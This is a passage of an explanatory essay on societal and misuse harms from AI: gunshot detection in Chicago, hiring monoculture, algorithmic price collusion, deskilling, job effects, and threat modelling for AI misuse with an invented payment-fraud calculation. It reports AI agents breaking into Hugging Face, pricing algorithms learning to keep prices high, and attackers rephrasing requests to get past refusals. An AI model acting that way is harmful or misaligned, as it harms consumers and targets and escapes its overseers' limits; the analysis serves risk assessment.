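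Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024. According to UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*, urgent response times then improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that had had sensors, roughly twice the improvement elsewhere. SoundThinking, which makes the sensors, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the analysis has not been peer-reviewed and ignores the seasons. The seasonal objection is serious because the analysis compared the six months before the switch-off, which included the summer, with the six months after it, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). But the season changed across the whole city, so the better estimate is the difference in improvement between areas with and without sensors, which is about two minutes, close to the delay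 in the earlier study. This estimate could still be too high if summer strains the more violent districts most. Rob Vargas, who wrote the analysis, told the city council that he had not meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a third category, structural risk. The first two categories focus on the last step before a harm, where a system malfunctioned or a person behaved badly. Structural risk concerns how a technology changes the incentives and constraints everyone faces. One of their examples is the European railways before the First World War, which ran well and which nobody misused. On one account of the war's origins, the tight timetables for moving troops pushed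 governments to mobilise early and all at once.

In Chicago, one city government bought the system and could switch it off. Structural risks are harder to deal with because a single actor who behaves better may change nothing or even end up worse off. They also involve no attacker, which is why Chin avoids the term "threat modelling" for the general study of how AI risks unfold. Chin also distinguishes externalities from second-order effects. An externality is a harm that falls on someone outside the activity, such as a longer wait for someone who has called the police. A second-order effect is a consequence of an earlier effect, such as political unrest after mass unemployment.

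### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Employers who all adopt a more accurate hiring tool can end up with worse staff. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for a simple market. Two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking, while the recruiters make their mistakes independently. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

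The proof needs two conditions besides some technical ones. First, when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must still be better on average than its second. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate, because a less accurate rival more often leaves good candidates unhired. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose whatever its rival does, even though both firms would hire better people on average if both used recruiters.

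A small case makes the result easier to see. Suppose three people apply, and only the best of them would be worth much to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which each pair of people in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best applicant first 57.1 per cent of the time and the algorithm does so 60.2 per cent of the time. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

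| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 43.8 per cent chance of hiring the best applicant, compared with 44.2 per cent if they had used separate recruiters. Firms that share a ranking both miss her whenever the algorithm puts her last, which happens 12.4 per cent of the time. Separate recruiters both miss her only 11.6 per cent of the time, because the second may notice her after the first has passed her over.

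The loss is small and occurs only over a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm put the best applicant first more than about 62 per cent of the time, the firms would do better sharing it than using recruiters. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. In one, three firms each get an average value of 0.551 from their hire with the algorithm and 0.552 with recruiters. In another, the loss is about 4 per cent. They also show that the effect disappears under some other standard assumptions about ranking errors.

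*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the damage is limited. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) Even when every firm chooses its source of advice selfishly, the firms together get at least half the value they would get from the best combination of choices. The result holds for any number of firms and sources, as long as no applicant has a negative value and each source is more likely to rank two applicants in the right order than in the wrong one. If advice is biased against some applicants, the guarantee weakens as the bias grows.

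Robert Kleinberg and his co-authors call the answer "rather reassuring", though a guarantee of half still allows a large loss. The guarantee also counts only what employers gain from their hires. If the applicants are equally good, the total is the same whoever gets hired, so it leaves out a person whom every employer rejects.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics, which scores people on how they play a set of online games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4 per cent every time. On average, the algorithms recommended rejecting 41.8 per cent of applications. If each recommendation had been an independent draw at that rate, about one person in 6,000 would have been recommended for rejection all ten times.

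That crude comparison exaggerates the effect of sharing a vendor, since weak applicants would often be rejected anywhere. Bommasani and colleagues offer a better comparison with a large earlier experiment, in which researchers sent applications to Fortune 500 firms and found rejections that looked independent. But such experiments use invented applicants with similar qualifications, so they lack much of the variation in quality that real employers see. Their study also didn't test whether the games predict good work. It is therefore strong evidence that the same people keep getting rejected, but weaker evidence that those rejections were mistaken.

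Buying from different vendors may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. The paper also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the firms had chosen applicants at random.

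However, random choice is an odd standard for that last result. All the simulated firms had the same vacancy, so if every firm had ranked applicants perfectly, 75 per cent of applicants would have had no interview. Being rejected by every firm is a problem when the cause is a shared mistake, so the figures on shared errors matter more than the figure on interviews.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

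Pricing software can also harm people through the way several copies respond to one another. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated competing sellers that each used a simple learning algorithm. The algorithm tried different prices, measured the resulting profit, and gradually favoured the prices that had earned the most, given what all the sellers had charged in the previous round. The sellers couldn't communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate.

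In experiments by Calvano and colleagues, pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high. Two algorithmic sellers typically gained 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopolist would make compared with ordinary competition. If competition gave them a profit of 100 and monopoly gave 200, they would earn between 170 and 190. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own for a few rounds, and then both gradually returned to the high price. A price cut therefore brought only a short gain, and the algorithms had learned to avoid it.

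The simulated market was simple and stable, and the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Real demand shifts long before then. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied a real market, petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Average margins rose by about 9 per cent at stations that adopted the software, but only where they had local competitors. In places with two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted it and rose by 28 per cent when both did.

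Better demand prediction should have raised margins even at stations with no local competitors. Margins there did not rise, which suggests that the software raised margins elsewhere by reducing competition. The study's main weakness is that Assad and colleagues had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly a station adjusted its prices.

The software worked for the owners of both stations, and drivers paid somewhat more. If the margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28 per cent increase in it would add a little over 2 cents. Competition law usually targets agreements between sellers, and there may have been no agreement here.

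### Losing skills and losing signals

A tool can improve people's work while they use it and leave them less able to work without it. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some practised mathematics with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version that used teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. All the students then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had used only books and notes, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the books-and-notes group.

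The experiment assigned classes to tools at random, so it is good evidence that easy answers can displace learning. It is a weaker example of harm from a system that works as intended, because the ordinary chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time. A more accurate chatbot might have taught students better, or they might have copied from it even more. The trial covered a few sessions, so it can't show which would happen over a school year.

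Experienced professionals may also lose skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards.

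The fall was probably not due to chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study compares two periods, and other things may have changed between them. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only about 25 per cent of patients, fewer than before the AI was introduced, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. A trial that randomly gave some doctors the AI for several months and then tested all of them without it would separate the effect of using the AI from a difference in patients.

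AI can also destroy information that people used to infer from others' effort. Employers could once learn something about an applicant from a carefully tailored cover letter, because writing one took time and ability. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. Before language models arrived, employers were willing to pay noticeably more for workers whose applications fitted the job. They stopped being willing to do so afterwards, because anyone could produce such an application in seconds.

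Galdin and Silbert then estimated a model of the market and removed the signal. Employers in the model hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These results simulate a complete loss of the signal, so they show what could happen in the market, not what has already happened. Some people also gain, including able workers who write badly and everyone who no longer spends an evening on a letter. Employers lose, as do good applicants with no other way to prove themselves. Each applicant gets the letter they wanted, but it becomes less useful as other people send equally good ones.

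### Jobs and influence

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap for young workers at 19 per cent. This does not mean that 19 per cent of young people lost their jobs, because a gap can also open when exposed occupations stop hiring while others grow.

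Critics of the original study pointed out that the decline began almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, before many firms could have reorganised around it. Interest rates had also risen sharply, and technology companies were cutting back after overhiring during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this by comparing occupations within the same firm at the same time, which removes any shock that hits a whole firm equally, but not one that hits junior programmers harder than other staff, as the end of a hiring boom might.

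Broader studies from 2025 found little effect. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* used Danish records to rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 1 per cent. The Yale Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the mix of American occupations. These results are compatible with a real loss among young workers, who are a small share of the workforce and would barely move an average. Young people have the most to lose from missing out on a first job, because many learn their trade there. If firms stop training juniors because AI does junior work, they may later run short of experienced staff, though each firm saves money in the meantime.

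*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) takes the idea of displacement much further. Its premise is that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. This dependence gives ordinary people influence even where they have few formal rights. If AI takes over the work, the dependence weakens, and neglecting human interests no longer does institutions much harm.

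Competition is also part of the argument, because a company that keeps people in charge when AI would be cheaper loses business, and a state that does so may fall behind its rivals. People who lose influence in one area can also lose it in another. For example, firms that no longer employ many people may use their wealth to lobby against the taxes that support people without jobs. None of this requires an AI system to disobey anyone or seize power, and each step may look like progress to whoever takes it.

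One objection is that people can have influence without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. Norway stayed democratic after oil revenue made its government less dependent on income tax. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners rely on laws that working people still uphold, and that Norway had strong institutions before it had oil. Neither case involves a state that could use AI to replace its police and civil servants as well as its other workers.

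Competitive pressure would remain even if everyone had a capable AI adviser that served them faithfully. A company director whose adviser correctly predicts the long-term harm of replacing staff may still replace them, because a rival will if she doesn't. This weakens another objection, that obedient AI would help people notice and resist the process, and so should make it easier for voters to defend their interests. The advisers help only if people can use them to reach and enforce agreements.

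The larger weakness is a lack of evidence. The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly every role that gives them leverage, and studies of jobs so far have found nothing close to that. It is a coherent account of how a long series of successful deployments could end badly, but nobody has yet measured how far any country has moved in that direction.

### When does a cost of change count as a harm?

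If every loss from a new technology counted as a harm, most progress would count as harmful. When a good restaurant opens, the one next door loses customers, but few people would say the new owner has wronged anybody. The customers are better off, and the neighbour had no claim to keep them.

Whether a deployment harmed people, and how much, depends partly on the baseline. Their situation can be compared with what it was before the deployment, what it would have been without it, or what it could have been with a better design of the same technology. The Turkish students who used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam than they would have with no chatbot, and they also missed most of the gain that the tutoring version could have given them during practice sessions. In the labour market, anyone who simply compared conditions with those in 2022 would blame AI for the effects of higher interest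 rates.

The second baseline, how things would have gone otherwise, is usually the fairest test of whether the deployment caused a loss. The third is more useful for judging whether someone should have done better. Hoffmann describes a scheduling system at Starbucks that matched staffing to predicted customer numbers and left workers with irregular hours and little notice. The company could have had most of the benefit from a system that also gave workers stable hours. An avoidable burden like this is much easier to call a harm than one that any version of the technology would impose.

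What people have lost also matters. Someone who calls the police in an emergency has a strong claim to a prompt response. Drivers have some claim to prices set by real competition, since the law exists partly to protect them from prices set without it. A graduate has no claim to a particular junior post, but a society that expects people to support themselves arguably owes them some way into work. Losses also differ in whether anyone gains from them. Most of what drivers overpay goes to petrol stations, so it is mainly a transfer. When two firms both overlook the best applicant, neither the firms nor the applicant gains anything.

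Responsibility should fall on whoever can see the effect and change it. This is easy to apply when there is one deployer. Chicago could measure its own response times, and Starbucks wrote its own staff rotas. It is harder with shared hiring software, because each employer sees only its own rejections. The vendor has every employer's records, which made the study by Bommasani and colleagues possible. A single station that dropped pricing software might lose money without lowering prices for long, so a competition authority has to act. Only governments could plausibly respond to a slow loss of human influence, and competition between them creates some of the pressure behind it.

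### What the property lists ask for

Some lists of trustworthiness properties name these harms. The European guidelines include them under human agency and societal well-being, and the self-assessment questionnaire that followed in 2020 asks developers whether a system could reduce workers' skills or make users rely on it too much. NIST's framework mentions harm to interrelated systems and gives the financial system as one example.

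But the lists provide no measure of lost skills. The European questionnaire asks whether there is a risk of such loss and whether the developer has taken steps against it, and a developer can answer both questions without testing any workers. It also sets no limit on acceptable loss. Performance tests can mislead here, since the Turkish students' practice scores would have made the ordinary chatbot look like a success.

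Researchers have measures for these harms, including unassisted performance after months with a tool, margins in places where one or all sellers use pricing software, and the share of applicants whom every employer rejects. Most of these measures describe a market or a workplace rather than a model, so a developer can't obtain them by testing the model alone. Fairness audits have the same limit. American guidelines compare the selection rates of different groups for each job separately, so a set of hiring algorithms could pass for every job while rejecting the same individuals everywhere.

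WTTW News reports that Chicago, seeking a replacement for ShotSpotter, asked suppliers for a system that covers the whole city and reports the location of incidents within 60 seconds with 95 per cent accuracy. One stated aim is faster emergency response. A system could meet both numerical requirements and still leave other callers waiting longer for the police.

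## How does threat modelling from the adversary's side work, and what does it add?

Threat modelling applies to harms that somebody intends, unlike the longer waits for Chicago's emergency callers, which nobody wanted. An analyst can start with the person who wants the harm, list what they would have to do, and ask which steps an AI model would make easier. The resulting threat model describes who might do harm, by what steps and with what resources, and where someone could stop them. Unlike a test of accuracy or reliability, it can count a skill against a system, because the analyst considers how useful the skill would be to an attacker.

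### The system as the attacker's tool

Software engineers developed threat modelling to protect their own systems. In 1999, two engineers at Microsoft proposed STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat, such as posing as another user or tampering with data. The same year, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised attack trees, diagrams of the routes to an attacker's goal and the steps along each. The American non-profit MITRE maintains a later catalogue, ATT&CK, which sorts the behaviour of real intruders into 14 tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and copying data out.

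The engineers behind an online shop, for example, list what a thief might want, work out how he could get it, and block those routes. They know the shop's software and can change it.

If the thief uses an AI model, the shop is still the asset under attack and the model is one of his tools. The model's developer can't repair the shop's defences and may never have heard of the shop. It controls only how much help the model gives, and to whom. Making the model faster and less prone to errors would strengthen it if it were the asset, but here it gives the thief a better tool.

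The older kind of threat modelling still applies to the model itself, because someone who steals its parameters can run it without safeguards. A developer therefore has to protect the model from attackers as well as prevent harm that the model could cause to other people.

### NIST's draft guidance

The fullest official account of the second task is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1. It is voluntary, covers only deliberate misuse, and addresses mainly the developers of large general-purpose models. It says developers should write "threat profiles" before training a model. Each profile lists an actor, the chain of tasks the actor would carry out, how the model could help with each task, and the resulting harm. One capability may need several profiles. For instance, a criminal gang and a state would use a model's skill at finding software flaws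 in different ways.

The guidance still appears to be a draft. NIST published the first version in July 2024 and the second on 15 January 2025, after comments from more than 70 experts, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Five days later, President Trump revoked an executive order that the draft cites as part of its basis. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, which is the latest event listed in *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's online policy tracker. NIST's 2026 draft on uplift covers one part of the subject, measurement.

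Developers use the method without waiting for NIST. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, starts from a set of catastrophic outcomes and uses threat modelling to work out scenarios that could lead to each.

### A payment fraud, step by step

The analyst first describes an actor by skill, resources and aim. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale for cyberattacks, from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For biological and chemical weapons, NIST suggests three profiles outside government: an organised violent group with some money, a single trained scientist, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. In an invented case, the actor is a gang of four with ordinary office skills and little money. They want to trick firms into paying a supplier's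 invoice into the gang's account, and they try five times a year.

The analyst then maps the four steps in the gang's path to the money and estimates the chance of success at each. Each estimate assumes that the gang has passed the earlier steps, so multiplying the estimates gives the chance of passing all four.

| Step | Chance without AI | Most that perfect help at this step could multiply thefts by |
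|---|---|---|
| Find a firm with a large payment due and learn who approves it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Persuade that person by email that the supplier has changed banks | 0.2 | 5 |
| Get the payment past the bank's checks | 0.5 | 2 |
| Move the money before the firm notices | 0.4 | 2.5 |

The gang passes all four steps in 2 per cent of attempts. With five attempts a year, the expected number of thefts is 0.1, or one every ten years.

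The next task is to find the steps that limit the gang. The second step matters most, since perfect help there would make thefts five times as frequent, while perfect help at the first or third could only double them. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework for evaluating AI cyberattack capabilities applies similar reasoning to real attacks, concentrating its tests on the phases that require the most resources from attackers. Murray and colleagues took their first list of attack types from that work, which drew on Google's records of attempts to use AI in attacks. They found the list incomplete for their purpose, because a label like "phishing" describes one step rather than the whole route to the damage.

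The developer then measures how much the model eases the limiting step. The most direct way is a trial in which two groups of testers, one with the model and one without, send messages to office workers who have agreed to a security exercise. NIST recommends trying cheaper tests first. A model that can't write a coherent business letter will not manage to pose as someone's supplier through a week of correspondence, so failure on the easier task is reassuring if the testers tried hard to get a good result. Success on the easier task is much weaker evidence that the model could do the harder one.

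Testers must also consider how many tries the attacker gets. A hacker can run an exploit against his own computer until it works, but one clumsy email may alert the target firm and end the attempt.

Suppose the trial shows that the model raises the chance at the second step from 0.2 to 0.5. The gang then passes all four steps in 5 per cent of attempts and can expect 0.25 thefts a year, or one every four years.

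The developer adds a safeguard that denies the gang this help in 80 per cent of attempts. In those attempts the gang carries on without AI, and in the rest it has the model's full help. The expected number of thefts is

5 × (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.13

NIST calls what remains after safeguards the residual risk and advises developers to modify or delay a deployment if they can't manage it adequately.

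### What a scorecard would have reported

The first four rows below show what a property scorecard for the same system might look like. These scores are also invented. The old assistant writes too badly to help the gang.

| Measure | Old assistant | New assistant, no safeguard | New assistant with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of business letters | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Time in service | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
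| Quality maintained in a second language | 80% | 93% | 93% |
| Requests for help with fraud refused | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Expected thefts a year, from the threat model | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Without the safeguard, the new assistant scores at least as well as the old one on every row of the scorecard, yet the gang steals two and a half times as often. With the safeguard, it has the best results on the scorecard but still leads to 30 per cent more thefts than the old assistant. The scores are correct, but they measure service to customers and reflect the firms that lose money only indirectly, through the refusal rate.

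The refusal rate can't replace the threat model either. A weaker assistant that also refused 80 per cent of such requests but raised the chance at the second step only to 0.25 would add 0.005 thefts a year. The stronger one adds 0.03, six times as many.

The threat model also shows where people other than the developer could act. If banks held payments to new accounts for a day, the chance that the last step succeeds might fall from 0.4 to 0.16. That would bring expected thefts back to 0.1 a year even with the unprotected model. But the threat model doesn't measure how much honest customers benefit from better letters, so it isn't enough by itself to decide whether to release the assistant.

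### Marginal risk depends on the comparison

Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what the same actors could already do with existing tools. If the gang had no useful AI before, the marginal risk in the fraud case is 0.15 thefts a year without the safeguard and 0.03 with it. But the gang may already have a free model that raises the chance of success at the second step to 0.4, and can return to that model whenever the new one refuses.

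| What the gang already has | Thefts a year without the new model | With the new model, no safeguard | With the new model and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| An older free model | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The older model reduces the new one's marginal risk from 0.15 to 0.05, even though the gang steals just as often with the new model in both cases. It also reduces the number of thefts the safeguard prevents from 0.12 a year to 0.04.

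NIST asks developers to count existing models among the alternatives, which is fair to a developer deciding about one release but can hide a large increase in harm over many releases. If ten successive models each raise the number of thefts by 10 per cent, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, while thefts rise to 2.6 times their original level. Murray and colleagues avoid this by using a fixed baseline, a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. But with a fixed baseline, a new model can be blamed for harm that would continue if its developer withdrew it. A government that wants to know how much danger AI has added should use the fixed baseline, while a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs a baseline that includes existing models.

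### Different actors, different distances

The same help from an AI system can matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 article from a Washington think-tank, describes this as a distance to harm. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder is everything the actor can use to reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and contacts. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, and AI may add others. The height of the gate represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how bad it would be.

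Nuclear weapons are the article's clearest example. A member of the public can learn about uranium enrichment from a model but still has no uranium or centrifuges. CSIS cites David Allison and Stephen Herzog's argument that AI may be more useful to a state that already has scientists, industry and a civilian nuclear programme but lacks some specialised knowledge. The main worry in biology has been about novices, so an analyst who applied that assumption to nuclear weapons would test the wrong people.

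The ladder is an image, not a method of calculation, and simply counting its rungs could mislead. In the fraud case, the chances of completing each step multiply, so better emails don't raise the gang's overall chance of success if it has no way to move the money.

Capability tests leave these questions open. In its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models from mid-2025 or earlier and could not rule out that most of them had crossed an early-warning line for biological and chemical risks. The lab said it would need detailed threat modelling before it could claim more. Its tests covered hazardous knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and refusals, but they did not show which actor might use a model to cause harm, or by what path.

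### Can it, how well, and does anyone?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence for a threat model into three stages. The first is plausibility, or whether a system can serve a malicious purpose even once. The second is performance, or how well it does so, including how reliably, at what cost, and how much better than other methods. The third is observed use, or whether people use it for that purpose in the real world.

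In the fraud case, a tester who gets one convincing exchange out of the model has established plausibility. The trial with office workers measures performance and gives the figure of 0.5. Neither measures how many gangs exist or how often they try, so the analyst needs police reports, account monitoring and incident databases for that.

The result of a plausibility test can depend on how the testers word the request. Goldstein and Sastry cite a study in which adding "Take a deep breath" to the request improved a model's performance. They suggest a safety margin, under which a model that falls just short counts as capable if further training or better tools could make up the difference. Evidence of observed use has the same gaps as the incident databases, and it comes only after somebody has misused the system.

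The framework covers only likelihood. Goldstein and Sastry leave severity and safeguards to others, so a developer who completed all three stages would still have no estimate of harm.

### Putting numbers on real attacks

Murray and colleagues, who include researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, have tried to produce such estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. Their basic formula extends the fraud calculation:

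expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

If 1,000 gangs like the one above each steal $200,000 when they succeed, the expected damage is $20 million a year without AI, $50 million with the model and $26 million with the safeguard in place.

AI can change any of the four factors. NIST describes three routes: automation, which allows more attempts; attainment, which makes each attempt more likely to succeed; and accessibility, which lets more people try. If a model takes over work that fills a fifth of an attacker's time, he can make 25 per cent more attempts in the same hours. For the 1,000 gangs with no safeguard in the way, that would raise the damage from $50 million to $62.5 million. If another 500 gangs that could not have tried before joined in, the damage would reach about $94 million.

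NIST warns that such effects rarely combine so simply. Attackers probably pick the easiest targets first, so extra attempts may succeed less often, but cheaper attacks may also attract more attackers.

Murray and colleagues began with estimates for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, threat reports and past cases. They then asked what would change if a model could solve increasingly difficult tasks from Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). For one scenario, nine human experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. For the other scenarios, language models played the part of experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The team then repeatedly drew values from the resulting ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

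The AI systems of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose further when the researchers assumed a system that could reliably do every task in the tests. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. No single factor accounted for most of the increase. This matters for testing because an evaluation that measures only whether attacks succeed would miss a rise in the number of attacks.

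The figures are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using them for decisions yet. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that an attacker succeeds at a given step. The simulated experts mostly predicted less added risk than the human experts and were more confident, which is a reason to distrust their narrower ranges. The risk models also assume that attackers can fully use a system's dangerous capabilities, so their results correspond to the 0.25 in the fraud case, not the 0.13.

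The choice of tests is the weakest part of the analysis for a fraud like the invented one. The closest of the nine scenarios is amateur phishing, which includes tricking firms by email. Murray and colleagues found no suitable test of skill at deceiving people, so they used the hacking tests. Skill at breaking a cipher may rise along with skill at posing as a supplier, but it is poor evidence for the number that matters most.

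### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably object that the probabilities are guesses. Their errors multiply, so if each of the four is a quarter too high, the result is about 2.4 times the true value. These errors affect comparisons less. The finding that AI makes thefts two and a half times as frequent depends only on the second step, where the chance rose from 0.2 to 0.5, because errors in the other three cancel out. A developer who can measure one step well may therefore learn how much a model changes the risk without knowing how large the risk is.

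The uncertainty has led to a dispute about what should trigger a decision. Schuett, Williams and colleagues commented on NIST's first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in a response of the same title for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit. They wrote that risk estimates alone should not decide whether to deploy a model. They also recommended capability thresholds, checks on whether evaluations and risk estimates are valid, and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its setting. Murray and colleagues reply in effect that a capability threshold leaves the risk unmeasured, so nobody can tell whether the safeguards it triggers are sufficient.

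Both positions have merit and are compatible. A capability test is a better trigger because two laboratories can run the same test and compare results. But somebody had to choose the level that activates the trigger, and that choice contains a guess about harm, whether or not anyone writes it down. NIST's second draft leaves the acceptable level of risk to each organisation. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed thresholds first among the five changes it requested.

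A second problem is that analysts can only model actors they have thought of. NIST suggests studying past attacks, consulting experts, running war games and adding new profiles as evidence arrives. It also suggests looking for crimes that aren't currently profitable. Skilled fraudsters may ignore a village charity with £300 in its account, but a gang with an automated system could try thousands of them. These measures help analysts anticipate variations on known attackers, but would have been less likely to help them predict the break-in at Hugging Face, where the attackers were OpenAI's own agents. Analysts can add the model itself to the list of possible actors, as Anthropic does when it assesses harm from a model's autonomous actions, but they are more likely to think of this after such an incident.

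Secrecy makes the results of threat modelling hard to check, but a published threat model for a biological weapon could show an attacker which step to get help with. NIST accepts that developers may share some details only with national security authorities. It also notes that governments know more about attackers, while developers know more about their models. Outside testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Goldstein and Sastry want research on whether these agreements deter testers from speaking up about dangers. They favour an independent body that would oversee the testing and could make findings public where necessary. Developers can also publish their methods and sources while withholding the sensitive steps. They have little reason to withhold anything about payment fraud, because the steps are common knowledge.

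Attackers also respond to safeguards. The figure of 0.13 assumes that a gang gives up on AI for that attempt after one refusal. If it instead rephrases the request and tries up to three times, with an independent one-in-five chance of success each time, it gets help in about 49 per cent of attempts, and expected thefts rise to 0.17 a year. NIST advises a margin of safety to allow for what attackers learn after release, along with monitoring and repeated assessment. Developers can also test safeguards against people who persist, which gives a more useful number than the refusal rate for single requests. But a threat model of this kind goes out of date, so one written only for the launch will not account for how attackers change afterwards.

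### Why the EU speaks of risk modelling

Threat modelling has little to offer where there is no adversary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, uses the term "risk modelling" for a structured way of working out how a systemic risk from a model might lead to harm. According to Chin, the code states that people often use the two terms interchangeably, but it uses "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

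Chin gives a better reason for avoiding the term, which is that some risks have no attacker. The risks listed in the code include cyber offence and weapons of mass destruction, where an attacker is easy to name, but also loss of control, where there may be none.

Without an adversary, an analyst can still map the path to a harm, look for the step that matters most and compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise. In Chicago, the limiting factor is the number of free officers, which the city could measure. The questions about skill, motive and existing tools don't apply there, and neither does a safeguard that refuses the wrong people, because everyone involved had a legitimate reason to use the system.

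## Can a list of properties be extended to represent dual-use capability?

A threat model can treat a system's skill as a risk, but many buyers, auditors and regulators work from lists of properties. These lists would be more useful if they could represent dual-use capabilities, such as finding flaws in software, which can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes.

### What the lists already say about misuse

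All three of the main lists mention misuse. The European expert group does so under technical robustness and safety. For a system to count as secure, its developers should consider "dual-use applications" and abuse by malicious actors, and take steps to prevent or limit them. The group sets no standard for what these steps must achieve, so even a weak filter would count as one.

NIST extends resilience to "unexpected or adversarial use (or abuse or misuse)" of a model or its data. The framework is voluntary, but an organisation that adopts it should check how well its system withstands such use. As with security, the wording suits a system under attack better than one that helps an attacker.

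Under the OECD principles, AI systems should work appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk, including under "foreseeable use or misuse". The principles aren't legally binding either, but they set a standard for the result, while the European sentence sets one for effort. A stronger model could fail this standard where a weaker one met it, because its added capability could make the risk unreasonable. The principles include no test for when a risk becomes unreasonable, so an assessor who wants a number has to get it from the properties that people know how to measure.

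### Why a more capable system never scores worse

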